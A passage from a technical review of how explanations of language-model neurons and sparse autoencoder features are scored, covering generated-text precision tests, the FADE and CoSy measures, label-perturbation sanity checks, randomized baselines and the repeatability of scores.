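If the neighbour of the "don't stop" feature fires on "bus stop", the explanation "the word *stop*" fits both texts and the scorer has to guess, so the score is about 0.5. With "*stop* after *don't*", the scorer gets the pair right whenever the text from the "don't stop" feature contains "don't". If 60 percent of those texts do and the scorer guesses on the rest, the score is 0.8. However, McCann's formula gives no credit for ties, so if the scorer assigned equal probabilities to both texts instead of guessing, the broad explanation would score 0 instead of 0.5. Counting each tie as a half, as is usual for AUROC, would fix this.

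McCann proposed the score with pseudocode but did not run it on any features. The closest thing to a trial is Delisle and Tan's test, which also takes hard negatives from specific related features. Unlike McCann's proposal, it chooses neighbours by decoder direction and keeps activating texts on which the neighbour also fires. Discrimination scoring with eight neighbours and four pairs each would require 64 judgments, fewer than the 70 in EleutherAI's detection test, so the amount of work is no great obstacle, although McCann estimates it at 32 times that of a detection score. With only 32 pairs, however, chance alone would typically move one feature's score by about 0.09.

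Features in different layers are the hardest case for the argument. The "plural nouns" features are spread over 18 places in the two models, each a particular part of a particular layer. As McCann points out, features in different layers can't be the same feature. The same label could still be right for all of them, because this kind of explanation describes the text on which a feature fires, and a model may well represent plural nouns in several successive layers. McCann acknowledges that some repetition may be harmless in this way and leaves separating it from the harmful kind to later work.

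Discrimination scoring would penalize the harmless kind. Suppose two features in neighbouring layers each fire on 1,000 texts, with 950 in common. Only 50 texts activate just the first feature, and many of them probably come close to activating the second. No explanation will score much above 0.5 on such pairs. Taking neighbours only from the tested feature's own SAE would avoid most of this problem, and adding the layer to the label would show readers which feature it refers to.

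McCann also proposes dividing an explanation's detection score by the number of features that share the explanation. This has the same fault, but more severely. A score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" would drop to 0.009 whether or not the label is accurate. The score would fall further whenever someone gave the label to another feature, and slightly rewording the label would restore it.

Layers don't account for all of the repetition. The 101 "plural nouns" features are spread over 18 places, so at least one place must have six or more. Ten features labeled "she" come from a single place, as do nine labeled "he". These features would be a good first trial for discrimination scoring. If texts that contain "she" activate only some of the ten, a more specific explanation may be possible for each. If the ten nearly always fire together, the repetition comes from the dictionary and the label may be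 as specific as it can be.

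## Tests on newly written text

In the reversed test, a language model, called the generator, writes new sentences that fit the explanation, and the researcher checks whether the component fires on them. Unlike finding hard negatives in natural text, this doesn't require a large collection of text or a rule for what counts as similar. In the earlier example, 1,000 of the 1,100 excerpts with "stop" did not activate the "don't stop" feature. If a generator wrote 20 sentences from the explanation "the word *stop*" with the same mix, about 18 would not activate the feature and would count against the explanation. A test with 20 random negatives would almost always miss the mistake.

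The share of new sentences on which the component fires estimates the explanation's precision. The sentences were not in the exemplar pool, although a generator that was given the exemplars can still copy from them. The estimate also depends on which sentences the generator tends to write. For example, a model asked for sentences with "stop" might write "don't stop" much more often than people do, or never.

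### 300 high-scoring explanations

The first rigorous audit of this kind was *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, by Huang, Geiger and colleagues. They sampled 300 GPT-2 XL neurons whose explanations had a simulation score of at least 0.8 in OpenAI's release. (They count about 1,700 such neurons, more than the 1,000 or so in OpenAI's announcement.)

Huang and colleagues tested each explanation on two sets of sentences, one for precision and one for recall. For precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and write a sentence around each. For recall, they searched a large body of text for tokens on which the neuron fires and had GPT-3.5 judge whether those tokens fit the explanation. Only the precision set was newly written. A manual check found more than 95 percent of the sentences valid. Most mistakes involved spelling, which GPT-3.5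 handles poorly because it reads tokens instead of letters, so they used a program to check those cases.

Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. The F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of the two, averaged 0.56. Explanations paired with random neurons had an F1 of 0.00, so the real ones were informative. But more than a third of the sentences written to fit an explanation did not activate its neuron, even though the explanations were among OpenAI's best. Across the 300 explanations, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the original score, but this is weak evidence about the score in general because all 300 scores were between 0.8 and 1.

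The audit counted any activation above zero as firing. This standard is harsh for recall, because OpenAI claimed only that such explanations cover most of a neuron's strongest activations. It is lenient for precision, because even a faint activation counted as a success. The precision of 0.64 is therefore the more damaging result.

Individual errors can also show how an explanation is wrong. One neuron explained as "days of the week" also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and the days it missed were not preceded by "on". Another, explained as "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", fired about as strongly when Huang and colleagues replaced the adjectives with their opposites. They inspected 100 explanations that failed to predict some activations and found at least six cases involving opposites. Most of the unpredicted activations were on unrelated but coherent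 concepts, as expected of polysemantic neurons.

Some failures could be due to vague wording. For example, the explanation "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" leaves it unclear whether question marks should activate the neuron. Two generators might interpret it differently and so produce different precision scores. The phrase "related to", which appears in more than 30 percent of OpenAI's explanations, is just as vague. Huang and colleagues suggest using a formal language instead, and *Semantic Regexes* (2025) describes features in a structured language of this kind.

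They also tested whether a group of neurons with similar explanations does better than a single neuron. A linear probe (a weighted sum of activations, fitted on extra sentences) reached an F1 of 0.73 with 16 such neurons, compared with 0.69 with 16 random neurons. Neither score is impressive, because a probe that always outputs yes would get 0.67 if half the sentences fit the explanation.

### Writing from the exemplars

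If a component does not fire on a sentence that fits its explanation, the explanation may be too broad, or the component may be unreliable, firing on some texts but not on similar ones. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested for unreliability without using explanations. GPT-4.1-mini read 15 exemplars with the active tokens marked and wrote ten new texts like them. A feature's "sensitivity" is the share of the new texts that activate it. In the terms used here, this is the precision of an ideal explanation, one that fits texts like the exemplars and no others.

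In preliminary trials, adding an automatic explanation to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. Tian and colleagues think this is because such explanations are sometimes too general. The result is indirect evidence that the exemplars contain useful detail missing from the explanations.

Most features had high sensitivity. Average sensitivity was between 0.85 and 0.87 for SAEs with a million features trained on Gemma 2 2B, and between 0.92 and 0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 features. But some features with high explanation scores had low sensitivity. In one of the larger SAEs, 1,347 features scored at least 0.9 on SAEBench's detection test. Of these, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 with 0.2 or less. Eight features with scores above 0.9 had a sensitivity of 0. SAEBench's test could easily miss low sensitivity, because most of its windows are random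 text and the rest activate the feature.

A sensitivity of 0 means that the feature fired on none of ten texts. If the ten were independent, the feature could still fire on up to 26 percent of such texts, at 95 percent confidence. But they came from a single request to the generator, so they are probably more alike than independent texts, and the uncertainty is larger.

### When the generator is at fault

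A sensitivity of 0 could also mean that the generator wrote the wrong kind of text. Tian and colleagues suspect that the new texts for three of the eight features began with the words meant to activate the feature. Across all features, about 30 percent of new texts had five or fewer tokens before those words. Most of these texts still activated the feature, but they failed more often than texts with longer openings. Adding a neutral sentence to the start of the texts for those three features would test whether position was the problem.

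The exemplars can also mislead the generator because they show only ten tokens on each side of the active one. A feature that depends on earlier context will look as if it responds to something simpler. Tian and colleagues therefore excluded features that fired on fewer than 90 percent of their own shortened exemplars, as well as features with fewer than 15 examples in two million tokens. This left 2,061 of the 10,000 features sampled from the SAE, so the results apply to fairly common features that need little context.

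A human check makes it unlikely that the failures are generally due to badly generated texts. Annotators compared each text with a feature's exemplars without knowing where the text came from. They judged 79 percent of the 62 generated texts that had failed to activate the feature "indistinguishable" from the exemplars, compared with 83 percent of the 24 texts that had activated it. The check used features with explanation scores of at least 0.9, but it did not separately examine the eight with a sensitivity of 0. At least one annotator was an author of the paper.

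People can also miss what a feature responds to. An annotator who had seen only exemplars such as "on Monday" and "on Friday" might accept "next Wednesday" as the same kind of text, although the days-of-the-week neuron responds only when "on" is present. The feature is then reliable, but both the generator and the annotator have misunderstood it.

Some features have gaps in what they respond to. Tian and colleagues mention feature absorption, in which a general feature for mathematics does not activate on algebra because a more specific algebra feature activates instead. "Mathematics" would be a natural explanation of the general feature, but it would wrongly predict activation on algebra.

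### Supposed reasoning features

The tests described so far start from an explanation or from exemplars. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, started from a label that researchers give to features after comparing two kinds of text. They took the 100 features whose activations differed most between step-by-step reasoning and general web text, then tried to show that these features do not track reasoning. They repeated this for several models, layers and sets of reasoning text.

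Ma and colleagues first tested the features by token injection. They found the tokens on which a feature fires most strongly in reasoning text and inserted a few of them into web texts of 64 tokens. They tried eight ways of doing this and kept the largest effect, measured by Cohen's d, the difference in mean activation divided by the pooled standard deviation. In the 14 main configurations, between 45 and 90 percent of the features had a d of at least 0.2, the threshold at which they count a feature as at least weakly driven by tokens. In two further configurations, the share was 43 percent.

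Those percentages include some small effects. With normally distributed activations, a d of 0.2 means that a text with inserted tokens has a higher activation than an unaltered one only 56 percent of the time. If only large effects count (a d of at least 0.8), the share is 23 to 66 percent in the main configurations and at most 8 percent for the two Gemma 2 models. A few words therefore strongly activate many of the supposed reasoning features in some models, but few in others.

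The second test covered features that injection had barely affected. Gemini 3 Pro was given a feature's strongest examples, proposed what the feature responds to, and wrote two kinds of counterexample: non-reasoning text that should still activate the feature, and paraphrases of reasoning text that should not. A non-reasoning text counted as a success if it reached half of the feature's highest activation on reasoning text, and a paraphrase counted if it stayed below 5 percent of that maximum. The search stopped after three successes of each kind or after ten rounds, whichever came first.

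None of the 248 features tested in the main configurations qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. One responded to phrases like "To … first need to … then" and fired on directions for tourists visiting a ruined temple. Another fired on instructions for packing china that used words such as "separately" and "individually".

These counterexamples are good evidence against "reasoning" as a label for these features. The result of 0 out of 248 doesn't show how often a label is wrong, because the search stopped after a few successes. Ma and colleagues also had no feature known to be genuine, so it is unclear whether any feature could pass. Gemini made the final judgment on counterexamples it had written. Some of them are debatable, since planning how to pack china involves a little reasoning. One reasoning text multiplies 63 by 400 in steps, but what appears to be its paraphrase says only that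 patterns like powers of ten make such multiplication simpler. A feature that tracks reasoning could reasonably not activate on that paraphrase.

### FADE's four measures

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, combine generated text, natural text and intervention in a set of four scores.

- Clarity compares activations on texts written from the explanation with activations on random natural text.
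- Responsiveness uses natural texts from different levels of activation. A language model rates whether the concept is absent, partly present or clearly present, and the score shows how well activations separate the clear cases from the absent ones.
- Purity uses the same ratings and falls when texts without the concept also have high activations.
- Faithfulness measures how much more often the model writes about the concept when the researcher changes the component's activation.

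Clarity and responsiveness are both |2 × AUROC − 1|, so an AUROC of 0.9 becomes 0.8 and chance (0.5) becomes 0. Because of the absolute value, a neuron that reliably activates less when the concept is present also scores well. The printed formula counts ties as losses, so a feature that never activates on any text would have an AUROC of 0 and get a perfect score of 1. The software probably treats ties differently, since many SAE features had low clarity. Purity is average precision, which averages the precision over all possible activation thresholds.

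One feature shows why clarity is useful. It fires on the expression "under someone's belt", but its description is only "belt". Responsiveness and purity are high because the strongly activating natural texts contain "belt", but clarity is low because a generator asked to write about belts writes about clothing. Puri and colleagues found a cluster of SAE features with this pattern.

Leaving out texts that only partly express the concept makes it easier to score well on responsiveness and purity. In one set of ratings by GPT-4o, about 25,000 texts expressed the concept partly and about 20,000 expressed it clearly. Leaving out the first group would remove more than half of the texts related to the concept, probably including many of the hard negatives.

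FADE also supports the finding by Huang and colleagues that a description with a high simulation score can still contain errors. Puri and colleagues examined descriptions that Choi and colleagues had written for neurons in a Llama model. The 10 percent with the highest simulation scores had only slightly better clarity and responsiveness than the rest of the sample, and their purity was worse.

They also compared four ways of describing features in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B. TF-IDF picks words that are unusually frequent in the activating texts. The unembedding method uses the words that the feature makes the model more likely to write. MaxAct* is their own version of the method that explains a feature from examples that strongly activate it.

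| Measure | MaxAct* | Neuronpedia | TF-IDF | Unembedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Responsiveness | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Purity | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Faithfulness | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

MaxAct* leads on the first three measures, but Puri and colleagues had used FADE to improve its prompts, so the comparison favours it.

Clarity was lower in a larger SAE. For MaxAct*, it was 0.57 with 16,000 features and 0.46 with 65,000. Puri and colleagues suspect that larger SAEs split concepts more finely, which makes their features harder to describe precisely. Tian and colleagues' results suggest that the features themselves may be partly responsible, because sensitivity also falls with SAE size when no explanation is involved.

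*CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea as clarity to image models. A text-to-image model generates pictures from the explanation, and the score is the AUROC for separating these pictures from natural control images by the neuron's activations. A second score divides the difference in mean activation by the standard deviation of the control activations. Generated pictures activated the neurons slightly more than natural pictures of the same class. The wording of the prompt matters, since close-up pictures work well for objects and more general pictures work well for scenes.

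Later work still uses the CoSy benchmark. *LINE* (2026) generates images of concepts while looking for an explanation, which CoSy then scores on generated images. If the two image generators have similar biases, such as always drawing a concept against the same background, an explanation could score well because of the background.

### Predicting activations and predicting effects

An explanation can correctly predict when a component fires even if it doesn't correctly describe what the component does. For example, a neuron might fire on years but have no effect on the rest of the model. Or several neurons might carry the same information, so changing one makes no difference. Testing for an effect requires changing the component's activation while the model runs.

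Huang and colleagues tested explanations by swapping activations between prompts. In their example, a model completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. The researcher runs this prompt again, but gives the chosen neurons the values they have for "The year after 2000 is". If those neurons encode the year, the model should now answer 2001. Huang and colleagues ran similar tests on GPT-2 XL, including tasks on numbers, verb tenses and capital cities.

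They chose the neurons in three ways: at random, by OpenAI's explanations and scores, or by measuring which neurons fire on the concept's words and not on other words in the test prompts. Neurons chosen by explanation had about as much effect as random ones on every task except numbers. Neurons chosen by measured activation had a much larger effect. In the first layer, swapping the top 20 percent of these had 80 percent of the effect of swapping the whole layer. The explanations were therefore a poor guide to which neurons matter, although the third method had the advantage of using the test prompts. They found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer as predicted, so these results are better evidence about groups of neurons than about any one explanation.

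The unembedding descriptions in FADE show the opposite case. They have the highest faithfulness, 0.29, and the lowest clarity, 0.38. This makes sense because they describe the words that a feature promotes, which need not be the words that activate it. A researcher who wants to find texts on which a feature fires should prefer an explanation with high clarity, and one who wants to change what the model writes should look at faithfulness. (Faithfulness uses the best of several strengths of intervention, and it does not check whether the resulting text still makes sense.)

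Ma and colleagues also tried amplifying three of their supposed reasoning features. Accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 37.9 percent to 13.6, 20.2 and 33.3 percent. The first two drops are large, although they call the changes minimal in their abstract. The results show that amplifying these features affects the answers, but not that the features represent reasoning, because amplifying unrelated features might lower accuracy as much. They could have tested this by amplifying some unrelated features by the same amount.

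### What new text catches and what it misses

Newly written text exposes overly broad explanations well, but it can't expose overly narrow ones. The two explanations of the "don't stop" and "can't stop" feature show this, again assuming that the scorer makes no mistakes and the generator uses "stop" as natural text does.

| Explanation | Balanced accuracy on held-out natural text with random negatives | Share of newly written sentences that activate the feature |
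|---|---|---|
| "stop" (too broad) | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| "stop" after "don't" (too narrow) | 0.80 | 1.00 |

If a feature fires on both "don't stop" and "can't stop" but its explanation mentions only "don't stop", every sentence written from the explanation will contain "don't stop". The feature will fire each time, and "can't stop" will never be tested. For the same reason, sentences written from the explanation can't reveal a second meaning that it leaves out. Natural text on which the feature fires reveals both problems.

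A generator can also miss the same cases as the explainer. Puri and colleagues give the example of a feature that responds to a concept only in English. A language model may describe the feature as representing the concept, without mentioning English, and a generator that writes in English will then produce texts that activate it. Natural text in other languages would show that the explanation is too broad.

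Natural text is also necessary for estimating how often an explanation is wrong in practice, because the generator determines how common each kind of sentence is in newly written text. But new text can test concepts that are too rare to find in natural text, and combinations that hardly anyone writes, such as the vocabulary of reasoning in a packing guide. Huang and colleagues make a practical compromise by using both. They test each explanation's precision on twenty new sentences and its recall on natural text that activates the neuron.

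## Tests where the right answer is known

When two scoring methods give conflicting results for an explanation, either could be wrong. Huang and colleagues found low precision in explanations with high simulation scores, but their result depends on the sentences that GPT-3.5 wrote. It is safer to test a scoring method on cases where researchers already know what the score should be. They can check whether a component's known correct explanation scores higher than wrong ones. They can also check whether scores are low for components that shouldn't have a good explanation, such as those of a network with random weights.

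### Many scores, two lists of numbers

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) compares 18 ways of scoring an explanation by writing them all in the same form. Each score compares two lists with one entry per input, the first giving the component's activation and the second giving whether the explained concept is present. For example, many studies of image models ask people whether an explanation fits the images that activate a neuron most. This measures recall, because it uses only inputs on which the neuron fires. Simulation uses the scorer's predictions as the second list and measures the correlation between the two.

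In this framework, studies differ in the formula, the source of the concept labels, the inputs, and whether the labels apply to whole inputs or to single tokens or pixels. Oikarinen and colleagues mainly tested the formula. In most of their experiments the labels came with the dataset, so the results show how well each formula works with correct labels. If a language model supplies the labels, it will add errors. The framework covers explanations of when a component fires, but not explanations of how it affects the network's output.

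### Removing and adding labels

Suppose a component fires on 10 of 10,000 excerpts and the correct explanation fits exactly those 10. A narrower explanation fits only 5 of them, and a broader one fits all 10 plus 10 others.

| Score | Correct explanation | Too narrow (5 labels missing) | Too broad (10 labels added) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
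| F1 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| IoU | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Correlation | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Balanced accuracy | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.9995 |
| Accuracy | 1.00 | 0.9995 | 0.999 |

Recall is 10/10 for the broad explanation and would still be 10/10 if the explanation fitted every excerpt. Precision can be perfect even if an explanation misses most of the excerpts that activate the component. Accuracy hardly changes when the explanation is too broad or too narrow, because nearly all excerpts neither activate the component nor fit the explanation.

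*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* uses two sanity checks that change a concept's labels. The missing labels test removes each label of the correct concept with probability one half. The extra labels test adds labels to random inputs until there are about twice as many labels. A score passes a test if it falls by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90 percent of neurons. Oikarinen and colleagues ran both tests on eight sets of real neurons, six from image models and two from versions of GPT-2, and on simulated neurons that match a concept perfectly.

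Only correlation, F1, IoU, cosine similarity and AUPRC passed. Eleven other scores failed, and the results for two more were inconclusive. Cosine similarity is correlation without first subtracting the averages. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarizes precision over all possible cut-offs for the scorer's grades.

The 90 percent is an average over the eight sets, and some passing scores were more reliable than others. For the output neurons of a network that recognizes places, removing half the labels lowered F1 and IoU for only 57 percent of neurons. Correlation fell for at least 97 percent of neurons in both tests on every set. In the two sets of hidden neurons, nobody knew the correct concept, so Oikarinen and colleagues used the one with the highest IoU. The near-perfect results of IoU and F1 on those two sets are therefore weaker evidence.

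An overly broad explanation of a neuron for one breed of dog will usually add other dogs, not a random mixture of images. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore repeated the extra labels test with real broader categories from WordNet, a database of word meanings. They describe the results as essentially identical to those with random labels, and the same five scores passed. But balanced accuracy fell enough for 65 percent of neurons, compared with none when the labels were random. This was still well short of passing, but the random labels had made balanced accuracy look worse than it was.

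The missing labels test also applies to methods that score an explanation on newly generated inputs. These methods label inputs generated from the explanation as positive and natural inputs as negative. Some natural inputs contain the concept, so their positive labels are missing. Both of CoSy's scores fail the test, but Oikarinen and colleagues point out that this insensitivity to missing labels is useful here, because the mislabeled inputs then have little effect on the scores. However, it also means that the scores can't detect when an explanation is too narrow.

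### Does a balanced test set help?

Most of the failures happen because the concept is rare. If a component fires on a share γ of inputs and its correct explanation is perfect, doubling the labels lowers balanced accuracy by

γ / (2(1 − γ)).

The extra labels lower balanced accuracy by 0.056 for a concept present in one of every ten inputs, but by only 0.0005 for a concept present in one of every thousand. F1 falls by a third in both cases. In a dataset of bird images, where every concept is present in at least 5 percent of the images, the extra labels lowered balanced accuracy for all neurons, compared with about 10 percent of the GPT-2 neurons.

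The threshold matters too. Among the output neurons of one image classifier, balanced accuracy fell by more than 0.001 for 23 percent, but by more than 0.0001 for nearly all. Oikarinen and colleagues reply that a rare enough concept will fall below any threshold. In practice, a drop of 0.0001 is useless because it is far smaller than the sampling error of any test with a few hundred items.

Testing on equal numbers of activating and non-activating excerpts does not solve the problem, because the concept is still rare in the text from which the negatives come. OpenAI's top-and-random sampling is a version of this approach. Oikarinen and colleagues imitated it with 25 inputs from the top 0.2 percent of activations and 25 random ones. For a simulated neuron that fires on 1 percent of inputs, the extra labels lowered the correlation (rescaled to run from 0 to 1) by 0.148 on all the data but by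 only 0.003 on the top-and-random sample. Correlation therefore passes the test on a uniform sample but fails it on the kind of sample that simulation scoring often uses.

The same thing happens to every other formula. In the example with 10,000 excerpts, the broad explanation wrongly fits one in 999 of the non-activating excerpts. A test with 50 activating excerpts and 50 random non-activating ones has a 95 percent chance of including none of the wrongly matched excerpts. F1, IoU and correlation will then all equal 1.00, as recall does.

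Oikarinen and colleagues note that such sampling is acceptable if researchers correct for it by weighting the items. But weighting cannot recover errors that the sample missed. Hard negatives can expose errors even when the formula is insensitive. For example, if the explanation wrongly fits 20 of 50 hard negatives, balanced accuracy drops to 0.80. Researchers therefore still need to choose negatives well when they use a sensitive formula.

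### Ranking more than a million pairs

The sanity checks test whether a score reacts to a damaged explanation. Oikarinen and colleagues also tested whether scores can pick out the correct explanation from many candidates. They mostly used neurons in the final layer of a classifier, where each neuron is trained to detect one class. They paired every neuron with every concept, which gave more than a million pairs according to the project page for *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. A good score ranks the correct pairs above the incorrect ones. They again measured this by the area under a precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and close to 0 for random guesses, since very few pairs are correct.

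The table gives the averages for twelve of the scores, with the ranking averaged over ten experiments.

| Score | Neurons whose score fell, missing labels | Neurons whose score fell, extra labels | Quality of the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | 0.88 |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | 0.87 |
| AUPRC | 96% | 99% | 0.84 |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | 0.81 |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | 0.81 |
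| Precision | 46% | 100% | 0.80 |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% | 0.80 |
| AUROC | 95% | 59% | 0.77 |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | 0.72 |
| Recall | 99% | 0% | 0.67 |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 88% | 60% | 0.66 |
| Rank correlation | 64% | 49% | 0.09 |

Correlation comes first, followed by cosine similarity, AUPRC, and then IoU and F1, which always produce the same ranking as each other. These are the five scores that passed the sanity checks, but the lead of F1 and IoU over precision and balanced accuracy is tiny. First place for correlation is also no endorsement of published simulation scores, many of which come from top-and-random text. (The top-and-random version had only 50 inputs per neuron, so some of its poor result may be due to the small sample.)

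The averages depend heavily on which wrong explanations are candidates. For one classifier with 1,000 classes, recall reached 0.999 when the candidates were just those classes. Oikarinen and colleagues then added 400 broader categories, each with its own neuron, and recall fell to 0.08. Balanced accuracy fell from 0.999 to 0.75, and correlation fell only from 1.00 to 0.94. In the two GPT-2 experiments, where the candidates were 500 common tokens, no explanation was a broader version of another, and recall did slightly better than F1. Any sensible score can distinguish "goldfish" from "bagpipes", so a known-answer test needs some wrong explanations that are nearly right.

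The ranking of the top metrics also depends on where the labels come from. In three of the ten experiments, the labels came from SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, and AUPRC ranked first in all three, with correlation second. These experiments are closer to the usual setup in automated interpretability, where a language model judges whether the explanation fits.

Cosine similarity came second, but it is sensitive to constant shifts in activation. Adding 1 to all activations of a set of neurons ruined the ranking by cosine similarity, though it makes no difference to the other scores. (The fall is from 0.99 to 0.01 in the appendix's text and from 0.90 to 0.04 in its table.) Such a shift doesn't change what the network computes if the next layer compensates for it, so Oikarinen and colleagues recommend correlation instead.

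This ranking may not hold for hidden neurons, because they may differ from output neurons. The sanity checks have a firmer basis, since the effect of rare concepts follows from the formulas. But passing them is only a minimum requirement.

### Networks and dictionaries with random parts

To get components that shouldn't have good explanations, researchers use null baselines, in which they replace something that training normally produces with random numbers. Heap and colleagues randomized the weights of Pythia models of many sizes, in several ways, and trained SAEs on the resulting activations. In many settings, the explanation scores and the measures of how well the SAEs reconstructed the activations were similar to those for trained models. They conclude that a high average score is not sufficient evidence by itself, and recommend routine comparisons with randomized models.

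In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model and randomized parts of the SAE instead. One baseline used fixed random directions for the encoder, which determines when each feature fires. Another used fixed random directions for the decoder. In a third, the "soft-frozen" decoder, each direction could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

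Korznikov and colleagues tested explanations of 200 randomly chosen features from each SAE for Gemma 2 2B. GPT-4o-mini described each feature from up to 15 of its strongest examples, then judged 50 activating sequences and 50 random non-activating ones. In the abstract, they report that the share of correct answers was 0.87 for the baselines and 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. In the main text, they report 0.88 for the soft-frozen version of one common type of SAE.

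These experiments randomize different things, which affects what one can infer from them.

| Baseline | Language model | When a feature fires | What a feature adds | Explanation scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heap and colleagues | random | learned | learned | similar to trained models in many settings |
| Soft-frozen decoder | trained | learned | kept near a random start | 0.88, against 0.90 for a trained SAE |
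| Frozen encoder | trained | random, except for the threshold | learned | above 0.7 for about 30% of features |

The explanations describe when a feature fires, and training still determines this in the soft-frozen baseline, so its high score is unsurprising. The headline comparison of its 0.87 with the trained SAE's 0.90 therefore doesn't show that random features are as explainable as learned ones. The frozen encoder is a much better null for this purpose, and the score did distinguish it from the trained SAE. About 70 percent of the frozen encoder's features scored 0.7 or less, while the trained SAE averaged 0.90.

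Even the soft-frozen decoder is only partly random, because training has considerable room to turn each direction toward something useful. A decoder direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its start can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to that start, whereas two random directions in this model typically have a similarity of about 0.02. This room exists even though Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any given direction lying within the permitted range of some starting point is below 10^−315.

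The gap between 0.88 and 0.90 is also uncertain, because it comes from a single run. If scores vary by about 0.1 from feature to feature, an average over 200 features has a standard error of 0.007, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of 0.01. The data would then be compatible with any gap from 0 to 0.04.

The same study tests SAEs, though not their explanations, against a known answer. Korznikov and colleagues created artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some very rare, and trained four types of SAE on them. All four accounted for about 71 percent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43 percent. So an SAE can reconstruct its input fairly well from components that mostly differ from the features that generated the data. Someone could still correctly describe when one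 of those components fires.

### Is the score uninformative, or is the explanation right?

Heap and colleagues' result has two possible readings, which correspond to the paper's two titles. The current title says that the metrics "do not distinguish" trained and random transformers. If explanations of a random network score as well as those of a trained one, the score may be high whatever the explanation. The original title, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, suggests that the explanations may be correct. A network with random weights still receives real text and turns each token into its own list of numbers. An SAE can learn a feature that fires on "stop" in such a network, and "the word *stop*" would then be an accurate explanation with a justified score.

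Chen's controls with shuffled explanations are evidence against the strongest form of the first reading, because they show that scores depend on whether the explanation roughly fits. Results from random networks cast doubt on whether an accurate explanation shows that the model learned the concept. Suppose that 80 percent of features in trained networks score above 0.8, and 76 percent of features in random networks do. A score above 0.8 then multiplies the odds that a feature comes from a trained network by only 80/76, or about 1.05. That score may still be good evidence that the explanation is accurate.

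Simple token patterns explain Korznikov and colleagues' results less convincingly. Some of their baselines' best-scoring features were for words of kindness and for expressions about future events and deadlines, which are broader than single tokens. But the language model in these experiments was fully trained, so its activations already grouped related words. An SAE with random parts can pick up some of that structure without having learned much itself.

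Korznikov and colleagues used only random non-activating sequences as negatives in their explanation test. The explanations could therefore differ in precision, in either direction, despite their similar scores of 0.88 and 0.90. Repeating the test with negatives that share the feature's tokens, chosen by the same rule for every SAE, would show whether the baseline's explanations are as accurate as they appear.

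Harder negatives would not necessarily separate trained networks from random ones. If a feature in a random network fires on every "stop", no search will find a counterexample to the explanation "fires on the word *stop*". A trained network's feature for "don't stop" depends on context, so the same explanation fails on "bus stop". A stricter test could therefore give the random network the higher score.

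Telling a trained network from a randomized one requires measuring the features themselves. Heap and colleagues propose measuring how abstract features are. A simple version would be to predict each activation from the current token alone and measure the variance left unexplained. That would be almost none for a feature that fires on every "stop", but a lot for one that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "can't". Randomized networks can also mix in some context, so this measurement, like the explanation scores, would need to be compared with results from a randomized model.

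## Repeated measurements: whether scores and rankings survive a new draw

Two research groups that explain and score the same feature will usually get different scores, even with the same method, because they draw different exemplars and test items. They may also use different text corpora or language models. A difference in score between two explanations, or between two SAEs, means little if it is no larger than the difference between two repetitions of the same measurement.

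Changing one thing at a time makes it easier to tell why a score changed. Drawing new exemplars shows whether the explainer would have written an equally good explanation from other evidence. Testing an existing explanation on new items shows how precisely the test measured it. Changing the model that writes or judges explanations shows whether the score depends on that model. Results from a new corpus are harder to interpret because a feature may respond to different things in encyclopedia articles and in source code, so different scores can each be correct for their own corpus.

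Yan and colleagues' bootstrap checks whether a method picks the same label again, but a method's score can be very different even when its new explanation is nearly the same.

### Two measures of agreement

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

ICC = between-feature variance / (between-feature variance + within-feature variance).

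Suppose features' long-run average scores have a variance of 0.004, and each feature's score varies around its own average with a variance of 0.012. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is 0.004/0.016, or 0.25. If the average feature scores 0.60 and one feature scores 0.70, the best guess for that feature's next score is only 0.625. Averaging over several draws shrinks the within-feature variance, so the ICC of the averages rises to 0.50 with three draws and 0.75 with nine.

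Even an accurate test will have a low ICC if all features are about equally well explained, because there are few differences between them to detect.

Top-k overlap measures whether the same features rank highest again. It divides the number of features that two top-k lists share by the number that appear on at least one of them. If two top-10 lists share two features, the overlap is 2/18, or 0.11. For two random lists of k features from a set of N, the overlap is about k/(2N − k), which is 10/490, or 0.02, for lists of ten from 250. The lift, which is the observed overlap divided by the chance overlap, is about five in this example, although eight of the ten features on each list are missing from the other.

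### Five draws, four corpora and two explainers

Van der Ben and colleagues used both measures on SAE features of two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They aimed for about 250 features per experiment. Gemini Flash scored all the explanations. It also wrote them, except where an experiment required a second explainer.

- Draw: five times per feature, they picked 10 excerpts at random from the 100 that activate it most strongly and had Gemini write a new explanation.
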